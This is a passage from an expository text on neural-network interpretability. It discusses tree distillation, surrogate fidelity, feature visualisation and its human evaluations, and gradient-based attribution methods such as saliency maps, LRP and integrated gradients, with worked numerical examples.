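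Suppose that a network with d yes/no inputs behaves exactly like some decision tree with s nodes and depth r. Finding that tree is still NP-hard in general for an algorithm that can only query the network. Boix-Adserà therefore assumes that the network's internal activations contain the tree's intermediate steps in a simple form. Each path from the top of the tree corresponds to an "and" statement, such as "steady income and no clean record". The *linear representation hypothesis* requires that, for each path S, some weighted sum of the activations φ(x) equals 1 when the statement is true and 0 when it is false:

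w_S · φ(x) = AND_S(x) for every input x, with the length of w_S at most τ.

In its first phase, the algorithm starts with the empty statement and adds one condition at a time. After each addition, it fits a *linear probe*, a weighted sum of the activations, to test whether the network represents the new statement. It drops the statements that fail and extends the others. The search stays manageable because, as Boix-Adserà proves, a network can represent only a limited number of such statements with small weights. In the second phase, the algorithm assembles the remaining statements into the tree that best matches the network.

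If all combinations of inputs are equally likely, the running time is polynomial in d, s, 1/ε, τ and the size of the network's representation. For other input distributions it also grows with 2ʳ, so distilling a network into a deep tree remains slow.

To test the method, Boix-Adserà generated random trees over 100 inputs, trained networks to imitate them and tried to recover the trees. With the most thorough search, the recovered trees of depth five matched on 100% of inputs in four cases and 97% in the fifth. The algorithm tested about 540,000 statements, roughly 0.02% of the possible ones. With the narrowest search, the recovered trees matched on 69% to 81% of inputs.

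These networks had learned from trees, which makes the test a favourable one. The theorem also requires more than the existence of a small tree. In the loan network, for example, the single unit has the same activation for (1,1,0) and (0,1,1), so no weighted sum can reveal whether the applicant has a steady income. The same holds for the other two inputs. A five-split tree describes this network perfectly, but the theorem doesn't apply because the network doesn't represent even the tree's first step. Boix-Adserà also accepts that many networks compute functions that no small tree can express.

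### What a high fidelity score can miss

When no small tree is exact, we have to choose between fidelity and simplicity. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* combines the two by minimising the surrogate's disagreement with the network plus a penalty for its complexity. Suppose we describe the loan network with a tree that tests one answer at a time. The full tree has five splits and never disagrees with the network, while "approve if the applicant has a steady income" has one split and disagrees on a quarter of cases. With a penalty of 0.05 per split, the full tree has the lower total, 0.25 against 0.30. If the penalty is 0.1 per split, the one-split rule is better, with a total of 0.35 against 0.50. The right penalty depends on how much complexity the reader can handle, so we can't determine it from the network.

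Even a high score leaves open what the remaining disagreement contains. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, examines this for networks that predict a number. The student is the linear model g that best fits the network f, and the *linearity score* is its fidelity:

λ(f) = 1 − E[(f(x) − g(x))²] / Var(f(x)).

A linearity score of 1 means that the network's outputs are exactly linear in the inputs, and a score near 0 means that the linear model predicts those outputs no better than a constant does. To check the score, Eshbaugh trained a network on noisy data from the curve y = x·sin(x). The network fitted the curve well, with an R² (the share of the variation it accounted for) of 0.98. Its linearity score was −0.01, as expected for such a wavy curve.

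In one test, a network predicted medical insurance costs. Its linearity score was 0.92, so the linear surrogate seemed to describe it well. But the surrogate predicted the true costs less accurately (R² of 0.67) than both the network (0.87) and a linear model trained directly on the data (0.78).

Part of this result is unavoidable. No linear model can fit the data better than the best linear model, so whatever gives the network an R² of 0.87 rather than 0.78 must lie in the 8% of its variation that the surrogate leaves out. The surrogate's drop to 0.67 is harder to believe. If all the fits were optimal on the same data, the 0.11 gap between the two linear models would be error that a simple linear correction could remove from the network, raising its R² to about 0.98. It seems more likely that the surrogate wasn't the best linear fit on the data used for scoring.

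Eshbaugh also trained models on Californian house prices, using only the middle 80% of the income range. The linearity score was about 0.65 there and in the richest tenth, but 0.29 in the poorest tenth. A fidelity score from one part of the population may therefore be a poor guide to fidelity in another. Although the middle range and the richest tenth had similar scores, the surrogate predicted prices worse than the network in the middle range and better in the richest tenth.

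None of this shows that a surrogate misdescribes the network, since fidelity is different from accuracy. But a surrogate can't explain why the network outperforms a simple formula if it leaves out what makes the network better.

### Rudin's objection

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues against using surrogates for decisions such as parole or medical treatment. A readable surrogate that always agreed with the network could replace it. If the surrogate agrees only 90% of the time, a tenth of its explanations are wrong, and users can't trust any of them unless they can tell which ones are wrong.

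Even a surrogate that agrees with the network may not explain it, because it can reach the same outputs in a different way. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS's scores, found that the model depended on race, and claimed that COMPAS did too. Rudin answers that COMPAS may depend on race only through age and criminal history, which are correlated with race. Rudin would call such surrogates "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations.

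Rudin proposes using a readable model from the start instead. Three short rules, based mainly on age and past offences, predict rearrest as accurately as COMPAS. Rudin finds that readable models often match the accuracy of more complex ones on tabular data with meaningful features, but concedes that deep networks have major advantages in computer vision.

The first half of the dilemma assumes that whoever holds the surrogate can use it in place of the original. But a defendant can't replace COMPAS, and a customer can't replace the bank's network. A perfect readable copy would be very useful to them, even though it would make the original unnecessary in principle. The second half of the dilemma still applies to them, because an outsider who fits a surrogate can repeat the mistake that Rudin attributes to ProPublica.

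The 90% argument is also stronger for some questions than for others. A surrogate that is wrong for one applicant in ten can still show roughly how a bank treats applicants overall, but it is a poor basis for telling one customer why she was refused. Where the errors fall also matters, and the leaf-by-leaf estimates of Johansson and colleagues can show this. The survey of combinatorial optimisation describes *interpretable companions*, which are lists of rules that approximate the black box on only part of the input space. Their designers try to cover as many cases as possible without losing too much accuracy, and users know that they have no explanation for the remaining cases.

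Another reply is to make the surrogate exact. *Unwrapping All ReLU Networks* (2023) proves that this is always possible for feedforward networks with ReLU units, which replace negative numbers with zero. Each unit is either on or off, and once we know which units are on, the network reduces to a linear formula. A tree can test the units one by one and put the right formula in each leaf. *Efficiently Transforming Neural Networks into Decision Trees* (2025) notes that the conversion may be only approximate for other kinds of unit.

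The tree can be very large, because twenty units have 2²⁰ on/off patterns, or about a million. Fewer can occur when the network has few inputs. With two inputs and one hidden layer, each unit switches on or off along a line, and twenty lines divide a plane into at most 211 regions. Chang, Dahlin and colleagues (2023), in *Exact and Cost-Effective Automated Transformation of Neural Network Controllers*, converted small networks that steer a simulated car out of a valley or balance a pole. Their trees grow polynomially with the width of the widest hidden layer, whereas earlier constructions could grow exponentially. They keep the network for running the system and use the tree to prove things about it, which was up to 21 times faster for the car and twice as fast for the pole. The exact copy is useful to a verification program, but a person may still find it hard to read because each split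 can combine all the inputs.

Requiring a simpler model to match the original exactly can make it harder for people to read. In *Born-Again Tree Ensembles*, Vidal, Pacheco and Schiffer (2020) converted random forests, which decide by a vote among many trees, into single trees that give the same answer for every possible input. The forests had ten small trees with 51 leaves in total. The shallowest equivalent single trees had 567 leaves on average, and even the versions with the fewest leaves had 227. Many of the splits only mattered for inputs that never occur in the data, such as a pregnant man. Removing every split that had no training example on one side shrank the shallowest trees to 33 leaves on average and barely changed accuracy, from 80.4% to 80.3%. The smaller trees are no longer guaranteed to match the forest on every input, but they are small enough to use instead of it, as Rudin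 recommends.

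## What does activation maximisation reveal about a unit?

Activation maximisation describes a single unit by finding the input that activates it most, whereas rule extraction and distillation try to describe a whole network. For an image network, the result is a picture, which a person has to interpret. Many researchers call the method *feature visualisation*.

Neuroscientists used a similar approach in the 1950s, when David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel showed images to a cat while recording from its visual cortex, and found a cell that fired strongly for a bar of light at certain positions and angles. We can study a network the same way, by searching a collection of photographs for the ones that activate a unit most. *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2019) points out that the most informative images may not be in the collection. And if a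 unit responds strongly to a photograph of a bird on a branch, we can't tell whether it is responding to the bird or the branch.

### Climbing towards the strongest response

Let a(x) be the unit's activation on the input x. Activation maximisation looks for the x that makes

a(x) − R(x)

as large as possible, where R(x) is a penalty for images that a person couldn't interpret. The search starts from random noise and takes many small steps uphill:

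x ← x + ε · (gradient of a(x) − R(x)).

Here ε is the step size. The procedure works much like training a network, except that the weights stay fixed and the image changes.

A unit with two inputs and the activation a(x) = 3x₁ + 4x₂ has no best input unless the inputs are limited, because doubling the input doubles the activation. Among inputs of length 1 (x₁² + x₂² = 1), the best one points in the same direction as the weights (3, 4). Dividing the weights by their length, 5, gives (0.6, 0.8), with an activation of 3 × 0.6 + 4 × 0.8 = 5. Subtracting the penalty R(x) = 2.5(x₁² + x₂²) from the activation, instead of limiting the length, puts the maximum at the same point. Starting from (0, 0), gradient ascent with step size ε = 0.1 moves to (0.3, 0.4), then to (0.45, 0.6), and halves the remaining distance with every step.

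If we know that a unit is linear, we can work out its response to every other input from the optimum, because the optimum's direction gives the ratio of the weights and its activation gives their size. Units in deep networks aren't linear, so their optimum reveals much less about how they respond to other inputs.

Activation maximisation can target either the logit or the probability of a class. The search can raise a probability merely by lowering the other classes' logits, and Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) got better-looking images from logits in *Feature Visualization*. But an image that maximises the "hartebeest" logit will probably also raise the "impala" logit, perhaps even further, because the two antelopes look alike. Nguyen and colleagues therefore prefer the probability (or its logarithm) for showing what is unique to a unit.

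### Why the raw images look like noise

Without a penalty, activation maximisation rarely produces a recognisable picture. When Nguyen and colleagues maximised the "bell pepper" output of CaffeNet, a version of AlexNet, they got something like coloured static, which the network still classified as a bell pepper.

Part of the reason is the number of pixels. A colour image of 227 by 227 pixels contains 154,587 values. If the activation has a slope of 0.01, positive or negative, with respect to each value, then changing every value by 0.01 in the direction that increases the activation raises it by about 15. The changes needn't form a pattern a person would notice. Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, add that the gradient often has large high-frequency components, which alternate from one pixel to the next, whereas natural images are mostly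 smooth. Olah and colleagues attribute some of these components to layers that skip positions or pool neighbouring values, which leave a checkerboard pattern in the gradient, but they say they don't fully understand the effect.

The simplest remedies are penalties. A norm penalty adds up the squares of the pixel values, which discourages extreme intensities. A total-variation penalty adds up the absolute differences between neighbouring pixels. A row of pixels with the values 0, 1, 0, 1 has a total variation of 3, while 0, 0, 1, 1 has only 1, so the penalty favours smooth areas over static. It also discourages real edges, which an image needs.

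Another remedy is to shift, rotate and rescale the image at random before each step. Olah and colleagues shifted it by up to 16 pixels (and then by up to 8 more), rotated it by up to 5 degrees and changed its size by up to 5%. Static that depends on the exact position of each pixel loses its effect after a small shift, so the search has to find patterns that still activate the unit after these changes. *SALVE* (2025) still combines random transformations with both penalties, to visualise features found by a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents a layer's activations using only a few active features at a time.

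Penalties and transformations improve the texture of the image more than its layout. A "bell pepper" image may show several scattered pieces of pepper instead of one whole pepper. The network may have learned to detect only shiny green skin, or the repetition may be a side effect of the search, since adding more skin is an easy way to raise the activation.

A *generative prior* gives more realistic images. Nguyen and colleagues describe a method that trains a second network, G, to turn a code h of 4,096 numbers into a realistic image. The search then adjusts the code instead of the pixels, to maximise a(G(h)) − R(h). But if the result is a whole pepper with a stem, the stem may come from G and not from the unit.

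Researchers have also tried to produce natural-looking images without a generator. Any image can be described as a sum of waves, each with a strength and a position. *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization* (2023) introduces MACO, which fixes the strengths at values typical of natural images and optimises only the positions. Instead of maximising the activation, *VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) adjusts an image until the activations it causes in selected layers have the same distribution as those caused by real reference images.

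Görgün and colleagues then fed visualisations of classes back into the network they were meant to explain. ResNet50, a standard image classifier, assigned only 29% of MACO's images to the intended class, compared with 99.9% of VITAL's. However, VITAL takes its reference images from the class itself or, for an inner unit, from the image patches most relevant to that unit. It is therefore closer to summarising photographs than the original method was, and may have the photographs' problem with the bird and the branch. To reduce this risk, it gives less weight to activations that contribute little to the target unit.

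### One optimum can hide another

Suppose that x₁ measures how strongly an image shows a cat's face and x₂ how strongly it shows a car body, and that a unit responds to either:

a(x) = max(5x₁, 4x₂).

For inputs of length 1, the optimum is (1, 0), a pure cat face, which produces an activation of 5. A pure car body produces an activation of 4, or 80% of the maximum, but the optimal image doesn't show this. A unit that computes 5x₁ and ignores cars has the same optimum.

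Olah and colleagues found a real unit of this sort in GoogLeNet, an image classifier also known as Inception V1. It responds to two types of animal face and to car bodies. Running the search again from different noise may not reveal the second pattern, because the runs often converge on similar images. Generating several images together, with a reward for differences between them, did reveal the cars. But this reward can also introduce unrelated details, such as eyes, because they make the images differ.

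A more recent approach is to replace the single best image with a sample. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, look for a distribution of images whose average activation reaches a chosen level, while staying as close as possible to the distribution p(x) of natural images. The solution is

q(x) = p(x) · exp(β · a(x)) / Z,

where β sets how strongly to favour high activations and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. If photographs of cat faces and car bodies are equally common, and β = 1, the sample contains about 2.7 cats for every car. The cars are less frequent but still visible. Zhou and colleagues draw these samples with a diffusion model, a type of image generator, and tested the method on the vision model DINOv3. The old question about generative priors remains, since the diffusion model decides what counts as natural.

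### Do the images help people predict a unit's response?

People can find an image meaningful without learning much about the unit from it. *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) measured how much people learn by asking them to predict the responses of units in Inception V1. Participants saw reference images for a unit, then chose which of two new photographs would activate it strongly. The references were either synthetic images, made with the method of Olah and colleagues, or the photographs from a large collection that activated the unit most and least.

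In the main experiment, ten participants chose correctly 82% of the time with synthetic images and 92% with photographs, and they were about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs. Without references, their accuracy was close to the 50% expected by chance. In a second experiment, with 23 participants, there was no significant difference between experts and lay people. When people saw only one reference image, they chose correctly 73% of the time with a photograph and about 65% with a synthetic image.

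Borowski and colleagues defend using photographs as the new images because the aim is to explain how units behave on natural inputs. This seems right, although the choice may seem to favour photographs as explanations. They deliberately made the task easy by choosing pairs from the two extremes of a unit's responses, so a score of 82% is closer to an upper limit than to a typical level of understanding.

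Defenders could still argue that the test missed the main advantage of synthetic images. Olah and colleagues had claimed that optimisation separates the causes of a unit's response from things that merely occur alongside them. If so, people who see synthetic images should be able to predict how covering part of a photograph changes the unit's response. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, tested this with 323 online participants and two of the researchers. Each question showed two copies of a photograph that strongly activated the unit, with a grey or coloured square covering a different part of each. Participants picked the copy they thought activated the unit more.

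| Reference images | Choosing between two photographs | Choosing between two covered copies |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 82% | 67% |
| Photographs | 92% | 66–67% |
| None | close to 50% | 60% |

The synthetic images helped a little, but no more than photographs did. Without reference images, people scored 60% by guessing from the picture alone. Always choosing the copy in which the main object is less covered gave 63%. The two researchers did only 1 to 6 percentage points better than the online participants, so lack of effort or expertise doesn't explain the low scores. Results varied widely between units, and for most units people did little better than chance.

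Both studies tested a single method from 2017. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) reports a similar test, with covered photographs and 174 participants, that compared several methods, including MACO. The choice of visualisation significantly affected how often participants were right. Görgün and colleagues found that 58 people rated VITAL's images as much clearer than those of older methods. Their participants judged how well an image matched a word or a set of real image patches, or described the image in their own words, but they did not have to predict what a unit would do.

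### Does the network treat them like photographs?

In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) propose a test that doesn't need human participants. If a synthetic "cat" image explains how the network recognises cats, it should activate roughly the same units in the layers before the output as photographs of cats do. They generated images for the class outputs of Inception V1, where we know what each unit should respond to. They then compared the activations with those from photographs, layer by layer, using rank correlation, which checks whether the same units are relatively active.

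They scaled the results so that 1 is the similarity between photographs of the same class, such as two cats, and 0 is the similarity between photographs of different classes, such as a cat and an aeroplane. The synthetic images' scores stayed close to 0 through roughly the first two thirds of the network and rose only in the last third. In those first two thirds, a synthetic cat was about as similar to real cats as photographs of flowers or pizza were.

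A difference in the earliest layers would be harmless, since these respond to simple things like edges and colours. But the low scores continue into layers that supposedly respond to parts of objects. Different paths can lead to the same output, so the rise at the end doesn't show that the network used the same path. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that the images don't explain how the network processes natural ones.

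The scale may score synthetic images slightly too low. Even photographs of a cat and an aeroplane share things like natural lighting and a background. A synthetic image without these could contain real cat features and still score near 0. But their absence would also be a reason for caution, because the network would be operating far from its usual conditions. Geirhos and colleagues also show that someone with access to a network can alter it to produce misleading visualisations while hardly changing its behaviour on photographs.

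### What a maximum can guarantee

Even if a search found a unit's strongest and weakest inputs exactly, and we knew its activation on both, we could only guarantee a prediction of its activation on a new input to within half the range between them. Guessing halfway between the two known activations achieves this, and Geirhos and colleagues prove that for neural networks no method of prediction can guarantee anything better. For any method, there is a network with the same strongest and weakest inputs for which the prediction is off by at least half the range on some input.

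Their second theorem covers an easier question, whether the new activation is closer to the maximum or to the minimum. A correct answer still can't be guaranteed for neural networks, even if the function is known to be convex or never to fall as an input rises. A known limit on how quickly the activation can change helps only if the limit is tight. According to their summary, only constants and linear functions of a single input allow reliable prediction for every question they consider.

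The input (0.6, 0.8) was a complete explanation of the unit with weights 3 and 4, but linear functions of two inputs fail in the theorems because the allowed inputs are different. Each input can vary between 0 and 1, as pixel values do. The activation 3x₁ + 4x₂ is then largest at (1, 1), where it is 7, and smallest at (0, 0), where it is 0. The same is true of 6x₁ + x₂. But at (1, 0) the first unit has an activation of 3, which is closer to the minimum, and the second has 6, which is closer to the maximum.

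These theorems are about guarantees, so they don't show that visualisations usually mislead. People in the first human study predicted responses far better than chance, so the images must have given them some information about those units. The limit in the theorems would also apply to someone who saw only the single most activating photograph. But with a collection of photographs, one can also look at those with middling activations.

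### Using the images as hypotheses

Olah and colleagues wrote that "by itself, feature visualization will never give a completely satisfactory understanding", and they used the images to form hypotheses that they could check against photographs. For one unit, the first synthetic image showed eyes and downward curves, which suggested the top of a dog's head. They then generated more images, designed to differ from each other, and some had no eyes, so the unit seemed to respond mostly to fur. Photographs broadly confirmed this, and one showed a spoon with a colour and texture similar to dog fur, which would have been hard to explain if the unit detected heads.

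Geirhos and colleagues similarly advise using the images to explore a network but not to confirm claims about it, and combining them with other methods. This seems the most reasonable position, because a hypothesis can come from an unreliable source if it is then tested separately.

Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, use visualisations in this way to check the directions that concept activation methods find for concepts such as "horse". They trained ordinary detectors for 148 concepts, then trained a second set using the first set's false positives in place of real examples. The second set was still 74% accurate, compared with 81% for the first. High accuracy therefore doesn't show whether a direction represents horses or, say, the fields around them. A synthetic image can suggest a mismatch, and the paper adds numerical tests of how well a direction matches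 its concept.

### A case where the answer was known

A visualisation is hard to check when nobody knows what the unit responds to. Bladon and Bent (2026), in *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2*, avoided this problem by studying a network that predicts brain activity. TRIBE v2 uses features from a video model to predict what an fMRI scanner would record at about 20,000 points on a person's cortex. Neuroscientists already know roughly what many regions of the cortex respond to, so we can compare the visualisations with their findings.

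Bladon and Bent ran the search five times for each of seven visual regions, starting from different noise each time. They maximised the predicted activity in the region minus the average over the rest of the cortex, because otherwise the images tended to activate many regions. They didn't use a generative prior, because a face in an image could have come from the prior.

The results mostly matched what neuroscientists would expect. Images for V1, the first visual area of the cortex, showed small, densely packed edges, and the patterns grew larger and more organised from V1 to V4. Images for the fusiform face area contained eyes, noses and mouths. Those for MT, which responds to motion, showed streaks like those in a long-exposure photograph, even though the search could only produce still images. The result for the place area, which responds to scenes and buildings, was less clear because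 its images consisted of straight lines that didn't look like any particular place.

This is encouraging evidence that the method can recover real selectivity, but it concerns the model, not the brain. Bladon and Bent leave tests with human observers for future work, so the agreement rests on their own reading of the images. The image generated for V3 also activated V4 more than V3 itself.

The best generated image for the face area had a predicted activation of 0.339, about four times the 0.080 of the one face photograph tested. Among the images from the face area's five runs, the one with the highest activation wasn't clearly the most face-like. Allowing colour raised the activation slightly, to 0.343, but covered the face in tinted, high-frequency texture.

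Bladon and Bent therefore recommend looking at several runs and choosing a representative image by eye rather than by how strongly it activates the unit. This works for the face area because everyone knows to look for a face. When a unit's role is unknown, the image that looks clearest may be the one that best fits what the researcher already suspected.

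## How do gradients show which inputs a prediction depends on?

Activation maximisation follows a gradient to change an image until a unit responds strongly. We can use the same gradient to explain a single prediction if we keep the image fixed and look at the gradient's value for each pixel. If that value is large in magnitude, a small change to the pixel would change the score a lot.

Reading slopes is a form of *sensitivity analysis*, which measures how much the output changes when an input feature changes slightly. For very small changes to feature i, the change in output divided by the change in the feature approaches the slope ∂f/∂xᵢ. This slope describes the network at a single input and may be quite different at another.

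*Sobol sensitivity analysis*, by contrast, is global. It lets every input vary over its whole range and works out how much of the output's variance comes from each one:

Sᵢ = Var(E[y | xᵢ]) / Var(y).

Here E[y | xᵢ] is the average output for a given value of xᵢ. Suppose all eight kinds of loan applicant are equally common, and the output is 1 for "approve" and 0 for "reject". The average decision is 0.75 for applicants with a steady income and 0.25 for those without. These two averages have a variance of 0.0625, and the decision has a variance of 0.25, so the index for income is 0.0625 / 0.25 = 0.25. The other two inputs have the same index. The remaining quarter of the variance comes from interaction, because the effect of each input depends on the other two.

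In *Application of Sensitivity Analysis Methods for Studying Neural Network Models*, Miao and Matveev (2025) computed Sobol indices for a small network that predicts diabetes from eight measurements. Glucose, body mass index and age mattered most. A network trained on only those three and insulin was about 80% accurate, compared with 82.5% for all eight inputs and 69% for the four least important ones. But precise estimates required up to 65,536 sample points even for this small network, and Miao and Matveev consider the method practically impossible for large image networks. For those, they changed one pixel at a time instead.

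### One backward pass for every pixel

Changing one pixel value at a time is also slow. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 values, so explaining one prediction would take that many runs of the network. *Backpropagation*, the procedure that computes slopes for the weights during training, can compute the slopes for all the pixel values in a single backward pass.

The network first processes the photograph, and we record which units are on. We then work backwards from the class score, whose slope with respect to itself is 1. To find a unit's slope, we multiply the slope of each later unit it feeds into by the connecting weight, then add the results. At a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, the slope passes through unchanged if the unit is on and becomes zero if it is off. We continue until we have a slope for every pixel.

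Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, turned these slopes into saliency maps. Near a given photograph I₀, they approximate the score for class c by a linear function,

S_c(I) ≈ w·I + b, where w is the gradient of S_c at I₀.

In a linear model, a pixel with a large weight matters more to the prediction, and the entries of the gradient w are interpreted the same way. Each pixel has three entries, for red, green and blue, and the map shows the largest absolute value among them.

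Taking absolute values hides whether brightening a pixel would raise or lower the score. This is often an advantage with photographs, because the sign can depend on whether an object is lighter or darker than its background. *SmoothGrad* (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a ball, which would have negative slopes if it were dark on a bright background and positive slopes if it were white on a dark one.

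Simonyan and colleagues tested whether the maps locate objects by entering a contest that required a box around the object in each image. They used the most salient 5% of pixels as a sample of the object's colours and the least salient 30% as a sample of the background's, then extended the object region to pixels of similar colour. Their error rate, with five guesses per image, was 46.4%, compared with the winner's 29.9%. But they had trained their network only on image labels, without boxes, so the maps must contain information about where the object is.

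### Occlusion

Computing a gradient requires access to the network's weights, but *occlusion* only requires running the network. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, slid a grey square across a photograph and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position. In a photograph of a Pomeranian with a ball, the probability of "Pomeranian" dropped sharply when the square covered the dog's face, and the network's top answer became "tennis ball".

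Occlusion also showed that a strong response inside the network doesn't necessarily determine the output. In a photograph of a car, the channel with the strongest response in the last convolutional layer detected the text on the car, but the classifier was most sensitive to the wheel.

The method needs one run per position, and the result depends on the size and colour of the square. It can also miss redundant evidence. The loan applicant (1,1,1) still gets the loan if we switch any one of her answers to "no", so testing the answers one at a time would suggest that none of them affected the decision.

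### When the gradient is zero

Gradients have a related blind spot. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, illustrate it with a network that has one input and one ReLU:

f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x).

The output rises steadily from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1, then stays at 1 because the ReLU has switched off. At x = 2 the gradient is therefore 0, even though raising the input from 0 to 2 raises the output from 0 to 1. This is called *saturation*. Real networks can saturate too, for example when one clear sign of a cat is enough and further signs don't change the output.

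The gradient is correct here, because a small change at x = 2 would have no effect. It shows what would change the score, but a person who asks for an explanation often wants to know what contributed to the score. *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (2017) likewise notes that sensitivity analysis explains a variation of the function and not its value. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2017) gives the example of a rooster photograph, where the map shows which pixels to change to make the image look more or less like a rooster to the network.

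A simple way to move from slopes to contributions is to multiply each slope by the value of its feature. This is *gradient × input*:

xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ.

According to *Not Just A Black Box* (Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues, 2016), multiplying a feature's gradient by its value estimates how much the output would change if the feature were zero, assuming the slope stays constant as the feature goes to zero. The estimate is exact for a linear model. For the saturated network it is 2 × 0 = 0, which is no better than the gradient alone.

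On images, gradient × input gives sharper maps, but some of the sharpness may come from the photograph. Smilkov and colleagues note that a black-and-white edge in the image can produce an edge in the map even if the gradients contain none. If black is encoded as 0, the map also can't highlight a black ball on a white background, however much the network relies on it.

Shrikumar and colleagues found a case where such methods missed real evidence. They trained a network to recognise DNA sequences that contain both the short patterns GATA and CAGATG. In the sequence they show, gradient × input missed GATA, while their own method, DeepLIFT, found both patterns. Instead of slopes, DeepLIFT uses the difference between each unit's activation and its activation on a reference input.

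### Deconvolution and guided backpropagation

Another group of methods changes the backward pass. *Deconvolution*, which Zeiler and Fergus introduced to show what activates a unit, runs the network's operations in reverse, from the unit back to the pixels. Simonyan and colleagues showed that this is the same as computing a gradient except at the ReLUs. A gradient passes back through a ReLU only if the unit was on when the network processed the image, while deconvolution passes back any positive signal, whether or not the unit was on. *Guided backpropagation*, from *Striving for Simplicity* (2014), requires both that the unit was on and that the signal is positive.

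| Input to the ReLU | Signal from the layer above | Gradient | Deconvolution | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | −2 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| −1 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| −1 | −2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Guided backpropagation blocks negative signals because they come from units that reduce the activation we want to explain. The resulting images are much cleaner, but they aren't gradients, and they can leave out real influences. In the small network above, the gradient at x = 0.5 is 1, the product of two negative derivatives, because raising x lowers the ReLU's output and lowering that output raises f. Guided backpropagation stops at the first negative signal and returns 0. It therefore misses inputs that act by switching off an opposing unit. The clean images are also weak evidence about the trained network, because later tests found that they look much the same when the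 weights are replaced with random numbers.

### Layer-wise relevance propagation

*On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) describes a method that starts from the score f(x) instead of its slope. *Layer-wise relevance propagation* (LRP) treats the score as a quantity of "relevance" and divides it among the units of the previous layer, continuing back layer by layer to the pixels. The total relevance must stay the same in every layer. Positive relevance counts as evidence for the class and negative relevance as evidence against it.

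In the basic rule, a unit k passes its relevance Rₖ back in proportion to what each earlier unit i contributed to it:

Rᵢ←ₖ = Rₖ · aᵢwᵢₖ / Σₕ aₕwₕₖ,

where aᵢ is the activation of unit i and wᵢₖ is the connecting weight. The relevance of a unit is the sum of everything it receives from the layer above.

Bach and colleagues stress that keeping the total fixed doesn't determine a unique way to divide it. In the loan network, for example, the applicant (1,1,0) has a logit of 1 + 1 + 0 − 1.5 = 0.5, which we can divide in several ways depending on how we treat the constant −1.5.

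| Treatment of the constant | Income | Record | Collateral | Constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave it out of the proportions | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | – |
| Give it its own share | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1.5 |
| Split it equally among the inputs | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | – |

Every row adds up to 0.5, but only the last one counts the missing collateral against the applicant.

The basic rule also becomes unstable when positive and negative contributions nearly cancel. If two units contribute 5 and −4.9 to a unit with a relevance of 1, they receive 50 and −49. *Layer-wise Relevance Propagation for Neural Networks with Local Renormalization Layers* (2016) sets out the *ε-rule*, which moves the denominator away from zero by a small amount ε. With ε = 0.1, the two units receive 25 and −24.5. These numbers are less extreme, but they add up to only 0.5, so half of the relevance is lost.

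LRP looks very different from a gradient, but Shrikumar and colleagues proved that the ε-rule reduces to gradient × input in ReLU networks as ε approaches zero, provided that the denominators include the constants. Over two layers, the share that reaches unit i through units j and k is

(aᵢwᵢⱼ / aⱼ) · (aⱼwⱼₖ / aₖ) · Rₖ.

The two aⱼ cancel. If k is the output, its relevance is its own activation, so aₖ cancels too and leaves aᵢ · wᵢⱼwⱼₖ, which is the activation of i times the slope. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) uses this result to compute the rule without fractions, which avoids having to choose an ε.

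This version of LRP therefore also has the problem with saturation. At x = 2 in the small network, the ReLU is off, so all the relevance goes to the constant 1 and none to x. The basic rule doesn't seem to avoid the problem, although Sundararajan and colleagues say that LRP does so by using a baseline. The proof doesn't cover other versions, such as those that give extra weight to positive contributions.

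### Integrated gradients

The slope at x = 2 is zero, but the slopes on the way from 0 to 2 aren't all zero. Sundararajan and colleagues therefore add up the slopes along the straight line from a baseline x′ to the input x. The *integrated gradient* for feature i is

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα.

As α goes from 0 to 1, the point moves from the baseline to the input. The integral is the average slope along the way, and the factor in front is the distance the feature moves. In the small network with a baseline of 0, the slope is 1 over the first half of the line and 0 over the second half, so the average slope is 0.5. The distance is 2, so the attribution is 2 × 0.5 = 1, which equals the rise in the output.

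The same holds for any number of features, a property called *completeness*:

Σᵢ IGᵢ(x) = f(x) − f(x′).

Completeness also lets us check the calculation. In practice, we replace the integral with the average slope at evenly spaced points. The small network gives 0.8 with 5 points and 0.96 with 25, and the gap from 1 shows how many more points we need. Sundararajan and colleagues usually needed 20 to 300 points to come within 5% of the integral, although a translation network needed 100 to 1,000.

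The method helped find mistakes as well as explain correct answers. One network sorted questions by the type of answer they needed. It correctly associated "how many" with a number, but it also treated the name "Charles" as a sign of a yes/no question. In a network for predicting the activity of molecules, several atoms received identical attributions even though they were bonded to different atoms. This revealed a design flaw that had kept the network from fully combining information about atoms with information about their neighbours.

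### The choice of baseline

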